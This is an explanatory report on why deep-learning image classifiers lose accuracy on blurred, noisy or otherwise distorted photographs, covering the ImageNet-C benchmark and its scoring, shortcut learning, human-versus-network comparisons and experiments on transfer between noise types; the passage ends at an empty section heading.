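# Why deep-learning image classifiers fail on distorted images

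## What image classifiers do and what a distortion changes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image one label from a fixed list, such as "Persian cat" or "golden retriever". Since 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs rather than following hand-written rules. They do very well on ordinary photographs. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) combined several networks and tested them on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The top five guesses left out the correct label for only 3.57% of the test images, compared with a reported human error rate of 5.1%.

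An image classifier's accuracy can fall steeply when photographs are blurred or given the grain of a cheap camera sensor. In this report, a distortion is a change that degrades an image's pixels but leaves its correct label the same. Much of the literature calls this a "corruption".

### Images as arrays, classifiers as functions

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers, for red, green and blue. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from He and colleagues that has become the usual test model, takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels. Its input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, often rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

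A classifier is a function f from such arrays to labels. The network computes a probability for every label on the list (1,000 of them for ImageNet), and f(x) is the label with the highest probability. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described their network, now known as AlexNet, as a differentiable function that computes p(label | image). Because the function is differentiable, a training algorithm can calculate how a small change to each of the network's millions of weights would change the output.

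AlexNet and ResNet-50 are both convolutional networks (CNNs). The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters, each covering a window of 7 × 7 pixels. Each filter slides across the image two pixels at a time, computing a weighted sum of the numbers in its window at each stop, and produces a 112 × 112 grid of responses. The weights are the same at every stop, so a patch of fur produces the same response in the top left corner as in the middle. Later layers repeat the operation on the responses of earlier ones while the grid shrinks to 7 × 7, and the last layer turns the averages over that grid into 1,000 probabilities. In ResNet-50, a batch normalisation layer after each convolution rescales the responses. At test time, it uses a mean and variance stored during training.

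A vision transformer (ViT), as described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), first cuts the image into square patches. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of side P, so a 224 × 224 image with P = 16 gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The network multiplies each patch by a learned matrix, adds a vector that encodes its position, and passes the sequence through attention layers. In each attention layer, every patch receives a weighted mix of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on the patches' content. Opposite corners of the image can therefore interact in the first layer, whereas in a CNN they can interact only after many layers.

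A ViT has to learn from data much of what is built into a CNN, including which patches are neighbours. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, their transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, the transformers matched or beat the ResNets. This complicates any comparison of the two designs on distorted images, because the transformer has often been trained on far more photographs than the CNN.

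### Noise, dropped pixels and rain

A distortion is also a function, from an array to an array of the same size. Here, c denotes the distortion and x the clean image.

For Gaussian noise,

c(x) = clip(x + ε),

where every entry of ε is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and "clip" resets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, add noise to their training images in this way. The severity of the distortion is σ.

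For dropped pixels,

c(x) = m · x,

where m is a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies the image entry by entry. Data packets lost in transmission can leave holes of this kind. Severity is the share of zeros.

A simple model of rain is

c(x) = (1 − a) · x + a · r,

where r is the brightness of the falling water and a is a map of opacities, close to 1 along a streak and 0 between streaks. (Real rain also wets the road and leaves drops on the lens, which this formula omits.)

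In all three cases, c(x) has the same label as x, so a dalmatian in the rain is still labelled a dalmatian. The network is trained on pairs (x, y) of clean image and label, then tested on pairs (c(x), y). The labels are as frequent as before, but the arrays come from a different distribution, a change called a distribution shift. For example, neighbouring pixels in a clean photograph mostly have similar values, but after strong noise they differ by large random amounts almost everywhere, a pattern nearly absent from the training set. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

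Ordinary test scores do not measure how well a classifier handles distorted images. Test accuracy is accuracy on held-out images, which researchers typically assume come from the same distribution as the training images (Modas, 2022, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*). They usually enforce this assumption by shuffling one pool of photographs and splitting it at random into training and test sets.

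If the mask m is all zeros, the image is black but still labelled "dalmatian", even though nobody could recover that label from it. Accuracy can therefore fall because the distortion has destroyed information or because the network fails to use information that is still there. Researchers can't distinguish these causes from the network's accuracy alone, so they need a second observer of the same images, which in practice has meant people.

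### Why training gives no guarantee

Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average loss over the n training images:

(1/n) · Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ).

The term for image i is near zero when the network gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability shrinks. The sum includes distorted images only if someone adds them to the training set. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the training images have the same loss, even if light noise sharply reduces the accuracy of only one of them.

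This leaves open which features of the image the network uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that works on test images from the training distribution but fails on images that differ systematically from them. In its toy example, a network learns to classify pictures of stars, which always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which always appear at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. A small fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when location no longer matched the category.

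*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) gives an even starker example, which Yin and colleagues use to explain the whole problem. Jacobsen and colleagues started with MNIST, a classic set of small images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. They added a single pixel near the left border of each training image and used its position to encode the digit, with one position for every 0, another for every 1, and so on. At test time they removed the pixel.

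A ResNet trained on the marked digits made no errors on the training set. Its error rate was 73.80% on the images without the pixel, although the two versions of each image look practically identical to a person. Guessing among ten digits would give an error rate of about 90%, so the network had learned something about the pen strokes, but very little compared with similar networks trained on plain MNIST, which classify the digits almost perfectly.

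The loss function explains this result. The pixel's position determines the label, so a network that reads only the pixel can assign probability 1 to the correct digit every time, which gives the lowest possible loss, −log 1 = 0. A label drawn uniformly from ten digits carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information. The pixel supplies all of them, so the strokes add nothing once the pixel is known. The strokes are still a good cue, but training has no error left to make the network rely on them more. Removing the pixel is one of the mildest distortions, a mask m with a single zero.

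Jacobsen and colleagues also tested whether the loss was to blame. They trained one architecture, an invertible network whose internal state keeps all the information in the input, twice on the marked digits. With the ordinary loss, its error on digits without the pixel was 57.09%. With two extra terms in the loss, meant to stop the network from leaving label information in the part of its state that the final decision ignores, the error was 34.73%. The architecture and images were the same, so the change in the loss caused the improvement, although the network still misclassified about a third of the digits.

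Natural photographs don't carry a code pixel, but some real cases are similar. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia largely from that hospital's rate of the disease. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on everyday photographs filtered down to fine detail that people can hardly see, and the models still exceeded 50% accuracy. Photographs evidently contain many cues that predict the label, and some of them are fragile.

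Yin and colleagues write that models lack robustness because "there is no reason for them to be robust". That seems right as a reason not to expect robustness by default, but it explains the failures themselves less well, because a network could also happen to settle on cues that survive distortion. Which cues a network learns depends on its architecture as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues note, for example, that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons. The argument also doesn't predict which distortions will hurt most, although texture is an obvious suspect for a fragile cue because blur and noise easily spoil it.

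### Average case and worst case

"Robust" has two quite different meanings in this field. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give a formula for each. Let D be the distribution of clean images with their labels, and C a set of distortions. Average-case robustness is

the average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y ),

where P is the probability over pairs (x, y) drawn from D. In words: pick a distortion at random, apply it to a random image, and ask how often the classifier is right.

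The average accuracy depends on how common each distortion is. A classifier that is right on 90% of blurred images and 30% of noisy ones scores 60% if the two are equally common and 84% if blur is nine times as common as noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the average with each distortion weighted by its approximate real-world frequency. These frequencies are hard to know, and ImageNet-C, the benchmark they built on this idea, gives its 15 distortions equal weight.

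Worst-case or adversarial robustness is

the minimum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ < b, of P( f(x + δ) = y ).

Here δ is an array added to the image, ‖δ‖ₚ measures its size (its ordinary length for p = 2, the largest change to any single number for p = ∞), and b is a small budget. The usual attack computes a new δ for each image, although the formula as written applies one δ to all images. Modas defines the attack per image, as finding the δ within the budget that maximises the network's loss for a given x and y. The resulting change can be invisible to a person and still make the network output any wrong label the attacker chooses.

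Visible sensor noise changes an image far more than an adversarial perturbation does, but in a random direction, whereas an attacker uses the network's weights to choose the most harmful direction. Good performance under one kind of change does not imply good performance under the other. Rain and lost packets are not chosen to cause errors, so the rest of this report focuses on the average case and discusses adversarial training (training on worst-case perturbations) only as a possible remedy for ordinary distortions.

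### The first measurements

Dodge and Karam (2016) reported the first large test of this kind on ImageNet in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. They ran four CNNs pre-trained on ImageNet on 10,000 of its validation images, ten from each of the 1,000 categories. They applied blur, noise, reduced contrast, JPEG compression and JPEG2000 compression one at a time, each at many levels of severity.

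Blur and noise did the most harm. With noise of standard deviation 90 (on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale), average accuracy fell below 20%, although the researchers judged that people could still recognise the images easily. Surprisingly, JPEG compression caused problems only below a quality setting of 10 out of 100. The networks also tolerated reduced contrast well. VGG-16, one of the deeper networks, was affected least, but all four networks showed the same pattern.

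Dodge and Karam also examined the filter responses of VGG-16 on a photograph of a Persian cat. Blur barely changed the responses in the first convolutional layer, but these small differences grew through the network, and the responses in the last convolutional layer were very different from those to the clean image. Noise was already conspicuous in the first layer, where many filters responded to the grain. Because this was one photograph in one network, it is more an illustration of a mechanism than proof of it.

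The remark about human recognition was an impression, but a year later the same researchers measured human performance in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017). They recruited 15 people online and asked them to tell apart ten breeds of dog, a task small enough for a person to learn. The participants studied 25 photographs per breed and could consult them throughout. They averaged 92.9% on clean images, excluding one participant who scored 8%. In the main test, each photograph appeared first at its highest severity, and a milder version followed only if the answer was wrong, so that nobody could recognise a noisy photograph from having seen it clean. The researchers tested three CNNs, including ResNet-50, under the same rule.

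People and networks were about equally accurate on clean images. People were much more accurate on blurred and noisy images, and were still more accurate after the researchers trained the networks further on the distortion being tested. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks lost it faster under noise. People's errors also had little in common with the networks' errors. When the distortion was severe, the networks without extra training assigned most images to one or two dog breeds, regardless of the breed shown.

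The human scores help distinguish between the two sources of error described above. If people can name the breed in a noisy photograph, the noise has not destroyed the information, and the network's failure needs another explanation. The study was small, with 200 test photographs and a training set of 250, so it provides little evidence of what a network could achieve with plentiful distorted examples. People also had a lifetime of experience looking at dogs, and at things through fog, dirty windows and bad light, which the networks lacked.

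## ImageNet-C: how robustness to distortion is measured

Dodge and Karam, like other early researchers, chose their own distortions and strengths. This makes results from separate studies hard to compare, and it lets researchers choose distortions that their new method handles well. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to prevent both problems by fixing the distortions and strengths in advance. Developers of large vision models were still reporting ImageNet-C scores in 2025.

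### Fifteen distortions at five strengths

The benchmark applies 15 types of distortion to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 distorted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images.

| Group | Distortions in the test | Extra type for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
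| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Saturation |

Most types of distortion in ImageNet-C imitate something that happens to real pictures. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise (scattered pixels of the wrong colour) from bit errors, and zoom blur from a camera moving rapidly towards an object. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Programs generate all the distortions, with random variation where possible, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

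Rain is not among the 15 distortion types. The closest type is spatter, which imitates drops of rain or mud on the lens, and it is one of the four extra types that researchers may use while developing a method. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore not direct evidence of how well a classifier works in falling rain.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 distortions, and to say so clearly if they do. They want to measure how a classifier copes with distortions it has not met before, as people cope with a new Instagram filter. Any other training images are allowed, and so are other distortions, such as uniform noise. This rule is rather loose, since uniform noise looks much like Gaussian noise. (A later benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, tests whether gains carry over to less similar distortions.)

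For quicker experiments, they also released a version based on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories. *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019) has one file for each distortion, containing the 10,000 test images at all five severities.

### One score from 75 error rates

Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under distortion c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) for that distortion is

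CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. Researchers usually write both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Lower scores are better.

Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet gets 88.6% of images wrong on average over the five severities. ResNet-50 has a CE of 80, so its own average error is about 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9%. Its 15 values are:

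- noise: 80, 82, 83
- blur: 75, 89, 78, 80
- weather: 78, 75, 66, 57
- digital: 71, 85, 77, 77

The 15 entries add up to 1,153, an average of 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, and the difference comes from rounding in the entries.

A classifier can earn a low mCE just by being very accurate on clean photographs, even if distortions hurt it badly. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second score, which counts only the errors that a distortion adds:

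Relative CE(c) = [sum over s of (E(s, c) − E(clean))] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, this gives (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0 / 45.1, or about 104%. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise raises its error rate slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. The relative mCE is the average of this ratio over all 15 distortion types.

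### Better on clean photographs, hardly better under distortion

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7 while relative mCE rose to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the gain came from better clean accuracy, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

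Averaged over all 15 distortions, AlexNet's error is 78.9% and ResNet-50's is about 61% (reconstructed from the rounded CE values). Distortion raises AlexNet's error by about 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 37. ResNet-50's lead over AlexNet shrinks from almost 20 points on clean images to about 18 on distorted ones.

But the conclusion that robustness "barely changed" depends on counting losses in percentage points. AlexNet gets only 56.5% of clean images right, so its accuracy has less room to fall, and under impulse noise its error is already 92.3%. Relative to their accuracy on clean images, AlexNet loses about 63% and ResNet-50 about 49%. By that measure, there was real progress between 2012 and 2015. Neither way of counting is obviously correct, and "barely changed" seems too strong if it is meant to cover both.

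The networks in the lower half of the table did better by either measure. DenseNets pass each layer's output directly to many later layers, and ResNeXts add up the outputs of many parallel branches. DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE, so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage. Larger networks also did better within each family. ResNeXt-101's mCE was 6 points lower than ResNeXt-50's, while its clean error was less than 2 points lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested whether smaller, simpler networks might generalise better. A compact CondenseNet with a clean error of 26.3% had an mCE of 80.8, and a smaller version had a higher clean error and mCE.

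### ImageNet-P and answers that flicker

A second benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures stability instead of accuracy. It turns each validation image into a sequence of more than 30 frames that differ only slightly, for example by sliding the picture one pixel at a time. The ten kinds of change include rotation, scaling, brightness, snow and noise.

The flip probability is the share of adjacent frames on which the classifier gives different answers:

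FP = P( f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁) ).

Noisy frames have no natural order, so each one is compared with the clean first frame instead. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten kinds of change.

On the scaling sequences, where the object only grows or shrinks a little, ResNet-18's prediction changes between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time, or between four and five times in a sequence of 31 frames. AlexNet's prediction changes 23.5% of the time. Over all ten kinds of change, ResNet-50 has an mFR of 58.0 and ResNeXt-101 has one of 43.2, so the newer networks improved a good deal on this measure.

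Flip probability does not depend on the correct label. A classifier that gave every image the same label would get the best possible score, zero, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much a network's top five predictions change between frames. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 are almost tied on this measure (78.6 and 78.3, with AlexNet at 100), although ResNet-50 is 12 points better on ImageNet-C.

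Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against worst-case perturbations that other researchers had already broken, unexpectedly produced one of the larger gains in stability. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with it lowered the flip probability on a small-image version of ImageNet-P by 41% in relative terms.

### Four objections to the design

Hendrycks and Dietterich say they divide by AlexNet's error because some distortions are harder than others, and dividing by a reference makes the error rates more comparable. They add that any reference will do, even one that is always wrong, which would make mCE a plain average of the error rates. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which uses a ResNet-18 as its reference on CIFAR-10-C, notes that the division cannot change how models rank on any single distortion.

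Dividing by AlexNet's errors can change how models rank on the average. AlexNet's error is 92.3% under impulse noise and 56.5% under changed brightness, so after the division one percentage point of error counts about 1.6 times as much under brightness as under impulse noise. Suppose model A has errors of 60% under impulse noise and 40% under brightness, and model B has 69% and 32%. A has the lower plain average, 50.0 to 50.5, but B has the lower average after the division, 65.7 to 67.9. The relative score is even more sensitive to AlexNet's results because its denominators are smaller. AlexNet's error rises by only 17 points under JPEG compression, so ResNet-50's rise of 23 points becomes a relative CE of 132.

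Scores from benchmarks that use different reference models also can't be compared directly, even when they look similar. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images, using 49 distortions and a different reference model. One of them, Qwen3-VL-30B, gets an mCE of 62.9, which can't be compared with ResNeXt-101's 62.2. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the error of a VGG-16 network. There the small network MnasNet makes almost twice as many errors under distortion as the reference (an mCE of 1.85, where 1 is parity), despite a clean accuracy above 97%. So even with a different reference model, mCE can expose weaknesses that clean accuracy hides.

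The severity levels are arbitrary in the sense that level 3 of one distortion need not be as hard as level 3 of another. *SwordBench* (2026) used ImageNet-C to test CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions, and found visible harm starting at severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only at severity 4 under shot noise. It left out severity 5 because the object was often too obscured to classify.

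Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the distortions to range from "negligible to pulverizing", so that the score would not depend on any one level of severity. Every model is tested on the same images, which makes the comparison fair. Hendrycks and Dietterich also call the classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman", but they did not test people on ImageNet-C, so this claim rests on smaller studies such as Dodge and Karam's.

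An average can hide a model's failures on single distortions. ResNet-50's average CE of 76.7 includes a CE of 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted glass blur, and a user whose camera sits behind textured glass should care only about the second number. Hendrycks and Dietterich partly address this by publishing all 15 values. Later benchmarks go further. *VLM-RobustBench*, for example, adds the worst-case drop and the rate of severe failures, and recommends these for judging the risks of deployment.

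Averaging over many distortion types is also useful because a method can help with one type but worsen the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried denoising images before classifying them. This helped with noisy images, but ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the denoising program also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. A test on noise alone would have made the method look successful. Stability training, which penalises a network for changing its output when noise is added, had earlier appeared to help with JPEG compression, but it made mCE worse at every setting they tried.

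ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage, as Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge. The project's instructions, reproduced in the software index Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend these saved files over freshly computed distortions so that everyone tests on identical images, but this means the noise test also measures some effect of compression. Dodge and Karam found that networks tolerate all but heavy compression, so the effect is probably small for most models. It could matter more for a method that depends on the exact grain of the noise, which compression partly smooths away.

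None of the four objections is to the use of simulated distortions itself. The study of 204 models examines whether scores on simulated distortions predict accuracy on newly taken photographs.

### From 76.7 to 19.6

Changes in training alone lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 23 points. The leaderboard reproduced by Ecosyste.ms lists a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 53.6, trained only on ImageNet with two data augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. Its clean error is 24.2%, slightly worse than the original's 23.9%, so the whole improvement came from handling distortions better.

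Much larger models have since achieved much lower mCEs. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, the lowest in its comparison of recent models. The researchers kept each pre-trained network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top, using clean ImageNet images. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Training data before the linear classifier | Clean error (%) | mCE | mCE if distortion cost nothing |
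|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion images selected from Instagram, plus other selected images and public datasets | 11.6 | 19.6 | 15.0 |
| PEcore | Over 40 billion image–text pairs | 10.7 | 22.7 | 13.8 |
| DINOv2 | A much smaller curated set of images | 12.7 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | Over 40 billion image–text pairs | 10.9 | 30.0 | 14.1 |
| Web-DINO | Images without curation | 14.1 | 31.2 | 18.2 |
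| Franca | Openly available images | 15.2 | 40.0 | 19.7 |

The last column is calculated using each model's clean error. A model that makes mistakes on clean photographs cannot reach an mCE of zero. If distortions did it no harm, its error on all 75 distorted copies would equal its clean error, and dividing by AlexNet's errors would give an mCE of about 1.29 times that clean error. DINOv3 is within 5 points of this floor, while ResNet-50 scored 46 points above its floor of 30.9.

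DINOv3's raw error rises by only about 3.6 percentage points on average when images are distorted. Even if the entire increase fell on severity 5, the highest level, the model would still classify roughly 70% of those images correctly, so most of the "pulverized" images must still contain enough information to identify the object.

The table also suggests a weaker link between clean accuracy and mCE. PEcore and SigLIP 2 are nearly equal on clean images but 7 points apart on distorted ones, while DINOv2 is less accurate than SigLIP 2 on clean images but clearly better on distorted ones. Comparisons with the 2019 figures require some caution because the newer models take images of 448 or 512 pixels a side, while the leaderboard's ResNet-50s take 224.

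It is hard to say how much of the progress is due to data. DINOv3 started from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images. Its developers grouped these by visual similarity and sampled evenly across the groups to select 1.7 billion. They then added images resembling those in selected datasets, as well as ImageNet itself, which alone supplied 10% of the training batches. The model learned from the images alone, without captions. Web-DINO has about six times as many parameters as DINOv2, but it was trained on uncurated images and its mCE is 7 points worse. This suggests that selecting the images matters, although the two models differ in other ways.

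A broader comparison, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests used six families of altered images, including ImageNet-C, and measured the share of correct answers that each alteration turned into errors. That share was about 3 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data and about 13 points lower with ten times as many parameters. These are correlations, and the models with more data also tended to be larger, so even the 3 points may overstate the effect of data. The largest DINOv2 did best, losing 10.3% of its correct answers, although some of the other models were trained on roughly 155 times as many images.

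All of these models follow the 2019 rules, which allow training on any images except the distorted ones. But the billions of web photographs used for training must include many that are blurred, grainy or badly compressed, so the 15 distortions may no longer be new to the models. Even Hendrycks and Dietterich's example of a novel distortion, a new Instagram filter, may not be new to DINOv3, which was trained on images from Instagram. The LAION-C test addresses this problem.

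## Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

Outside a benchmark, a classifier will eventually meet distortions it wasn't trained on, so it matters how much training on one distortion helps with others. An improvement on distortions absent from training is called transfer. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found almost no transfer between two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Two years later, a second team at the same university used milder noise and a different training method, and found considerable transfer.

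### People and networks on the same images

ImageNet's labels include over a hundred breeds of dog, which few people can name. Geirhos and colleagues therefore grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They took a network's answer to be the category whose ImageNet labels had the highest total probability.

Each image appeared on a screen for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 200. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The experiment used the brief display and the noise pattern to limit the brain's use of feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones, because the networks pass an image through their layers only once.

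The 12 experiments each tested a different kind of change to the image and together produced 82,880 human trials. Each experiment had only three to six participants, including one of the researchers in most cases. The large number of trials per person and the controlled laboratory conditions partly make up for this.

The researchers compared these people with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs: VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. People and networks did about equally well when an image lost its colour. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better under blur, rotation and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. As the images got worse, the networks also gave the same few answers more often, as Dodge and Karam's networks did with dog breeds. ResNet-152 labelled almost every image as a bottle when the uniform noise was strong.

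### Specialists that fail on a similar noise

In the second half of the study, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from random weights on distorted images, with 16 outputs instead of 1,000. Some networks trained on a single distortion, some on uniform noise plus one other condition, and two on every condition except one kind of noise. The strength of the distortion varied randomly from image to image, over the same levels as in the tests.

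The networks trained on one distortion beat people by a large margin on that distortion. This shows that the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the object and that a ResNet-50 can use it, which rules out two simple explanations of the earlier failures.

On other distortions, the same training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt in others. Most surprisingly, a network trained on either uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on the other. There are no human scores for salt-and-pepper noise, but the researchers' informal comparisons suggested that people would find the two kinds of noise about equally hard.

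Training on a wider range of distortions barely helped. Two networks were each trained on every condition except one of the two noises. They reached high accuracy on the eight conditions they had seen, which included blur, rotation, low contrast and the other noise, but scored between 11% and 14% on the missing noise. Guessing gives 6.25%, and a network trained on the missing noise scores above 70%.

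Networks trained on two conditions improved on a few others, but they also trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100. A network trained only on uniform noise improved with the longer training too, so Geirhos and colleagues suspect that much of the gain came from the extra training time.

### How the two noises differ

Before adding either kind of noise, the researchers converted the image to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 30%. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), each pixel value v became 0.3v + 0.35, so all values lay between 0.35 and 0.65.

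Uniform noise of width w then adds a number drawn evenly from the range −w to w. Salt-and-pepper noise with probability p replaces a pixel with 0 or 1 with that probability, and otherwise leaves it alone. The study used several levels of each, including w = 0.35 and p = 0.35. At a mid-grey pixel (0.5), these two levels give:

- uniform: variance = w²/3 = 0.35²/3 ≈ 0.041, standard deviation ≈ 0.20
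- salt-and-pepper: variance = p × 0.5² = 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.088, standard deviation ≈ 0.30

Salt-and-pepper noise also lowers the contrast of the underlying image. After the noise, a pixel of value v has an average value of (1 − p)v + p/2, which is 0.65v + 0.175 here. Two pixels that differed by 0.1 now differ by 0.065 on average, so contrast falls to 65% of its previous level. Uniform noise of ±0.35 leaves every pixel's average value unchanged, and because the images' contrast was already reduced, no pixel goes below 0 or above 1.

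The salt-and-pepper noise is about 2.25 times as strong relative to the remaining contrast. Averaging over n pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of √n, so a filter that only averages would need about five times as many pixels for an equally clean result.

This difference in strength can't explain why the networks failed, because they trained on many noise levels. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise had seen standard deviations of 0.16 (p = 0.10) and 0.22 (p = 0.20), which are below and above the 0.20 of uniform noise at ±0.35. The network trained on uniform noise had also seen noise both weaker and stronger than salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.35, including uniform noise of ±0.6, which has a standard deviation of about 0.33.

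A better explanation may be that the two kinds of noise require different strategies. Salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.35 leaves 65% of the pixels unchanged and sets the rest to exactly 0 or 1, values that never occur in the low-contrast image. A program could therefore find every damaged pixel and fill it in from its neighbours. Uniform noise changes every pixel by an unknown amount, so this method doesn't work and the network has to average pixels instead.

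This explanation is a guess, since Geirhos and colleagues measured the networks' answers and did not look for such a strategy inside them. It also accounts less well for the failure of a network trained on uniform noise and tested on salt-and-pepper noise. Averaging should help somewhat against salt-and-pepper noise, and the network had already seen many black and white specks in training. At the highest noise level, ±0.9, 44.4% of the pixels hit the limits of 0 or 1. But little of the object can have been visible in those images, so the network may have learned almost nothing from them.

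### How far the result extends

The greyscale and low contrast can't explain why a network trained on one noise fails on the other, because both sets of noisy images were prepared the same way. They do complicate the results for the other networks. For a network trained on blurred photographs at full contrast, a noisy test image would have both lower contrast and added noise, so its poor score doesn't measure the effect of noise alone.

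The researchers used only about a fifth of ImageNet and trained one network per distortion, without repeats to measure how much the scores vary by chance. In an appendix to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used the full ImageNet training set. They trained ResNet-50s on selected ImageNet-C distortions, choosing a distortion and a severity at random for each image. They report some transfer to other distortions, but overall the networks were robust only to those they had been trained on. So the failure can occur without a small dataset or an unusual image format.

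Blur gives a more mixed result. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took a VGG-16 trained on sharp photographs and trained it for three more passes through the data, with various mixtures of blur. Defocus spreads each point of the image into a disc, horizontal motion spreads it into a line, and camera shake spreads it along an irregular path. The researchers generated 100 such paths. The table shows how often the correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

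| Test images | No extra training (%) | Sharp + defocus (%) | Defocus only (%) | Sharp + camera shake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.0 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 79.6 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion, length 8 | 83.3 | 80.6 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Training on images blurred by camera shake recovered most of the accuracy lost to defocus and to horizontal motion. Training on defocused images improved accuracy on camera shake but slightly reduced it on horizontal motion. This is probably because camera shake gives more varied training blur, with irregular paths that run in many directions, while defocus always has the same symmetrical shape.

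The "defocus only" network trained without sharp images, and its accuracy on them fell to 16.1%. A network can apparently become so specialised in one distortion that it does badly even on undistorted photographs. Geirhos and colleagues' single-distortion networks also trained without ordinary photographs, which may have contributed to their failures in the noise experiment. The lack of ordinary photographs can't be the whole explanation, because the two networks that trained on eight conditions had ordinary colour photographs among them and still scored below 15% on the noise left out of their training.

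### A recipe that transfers

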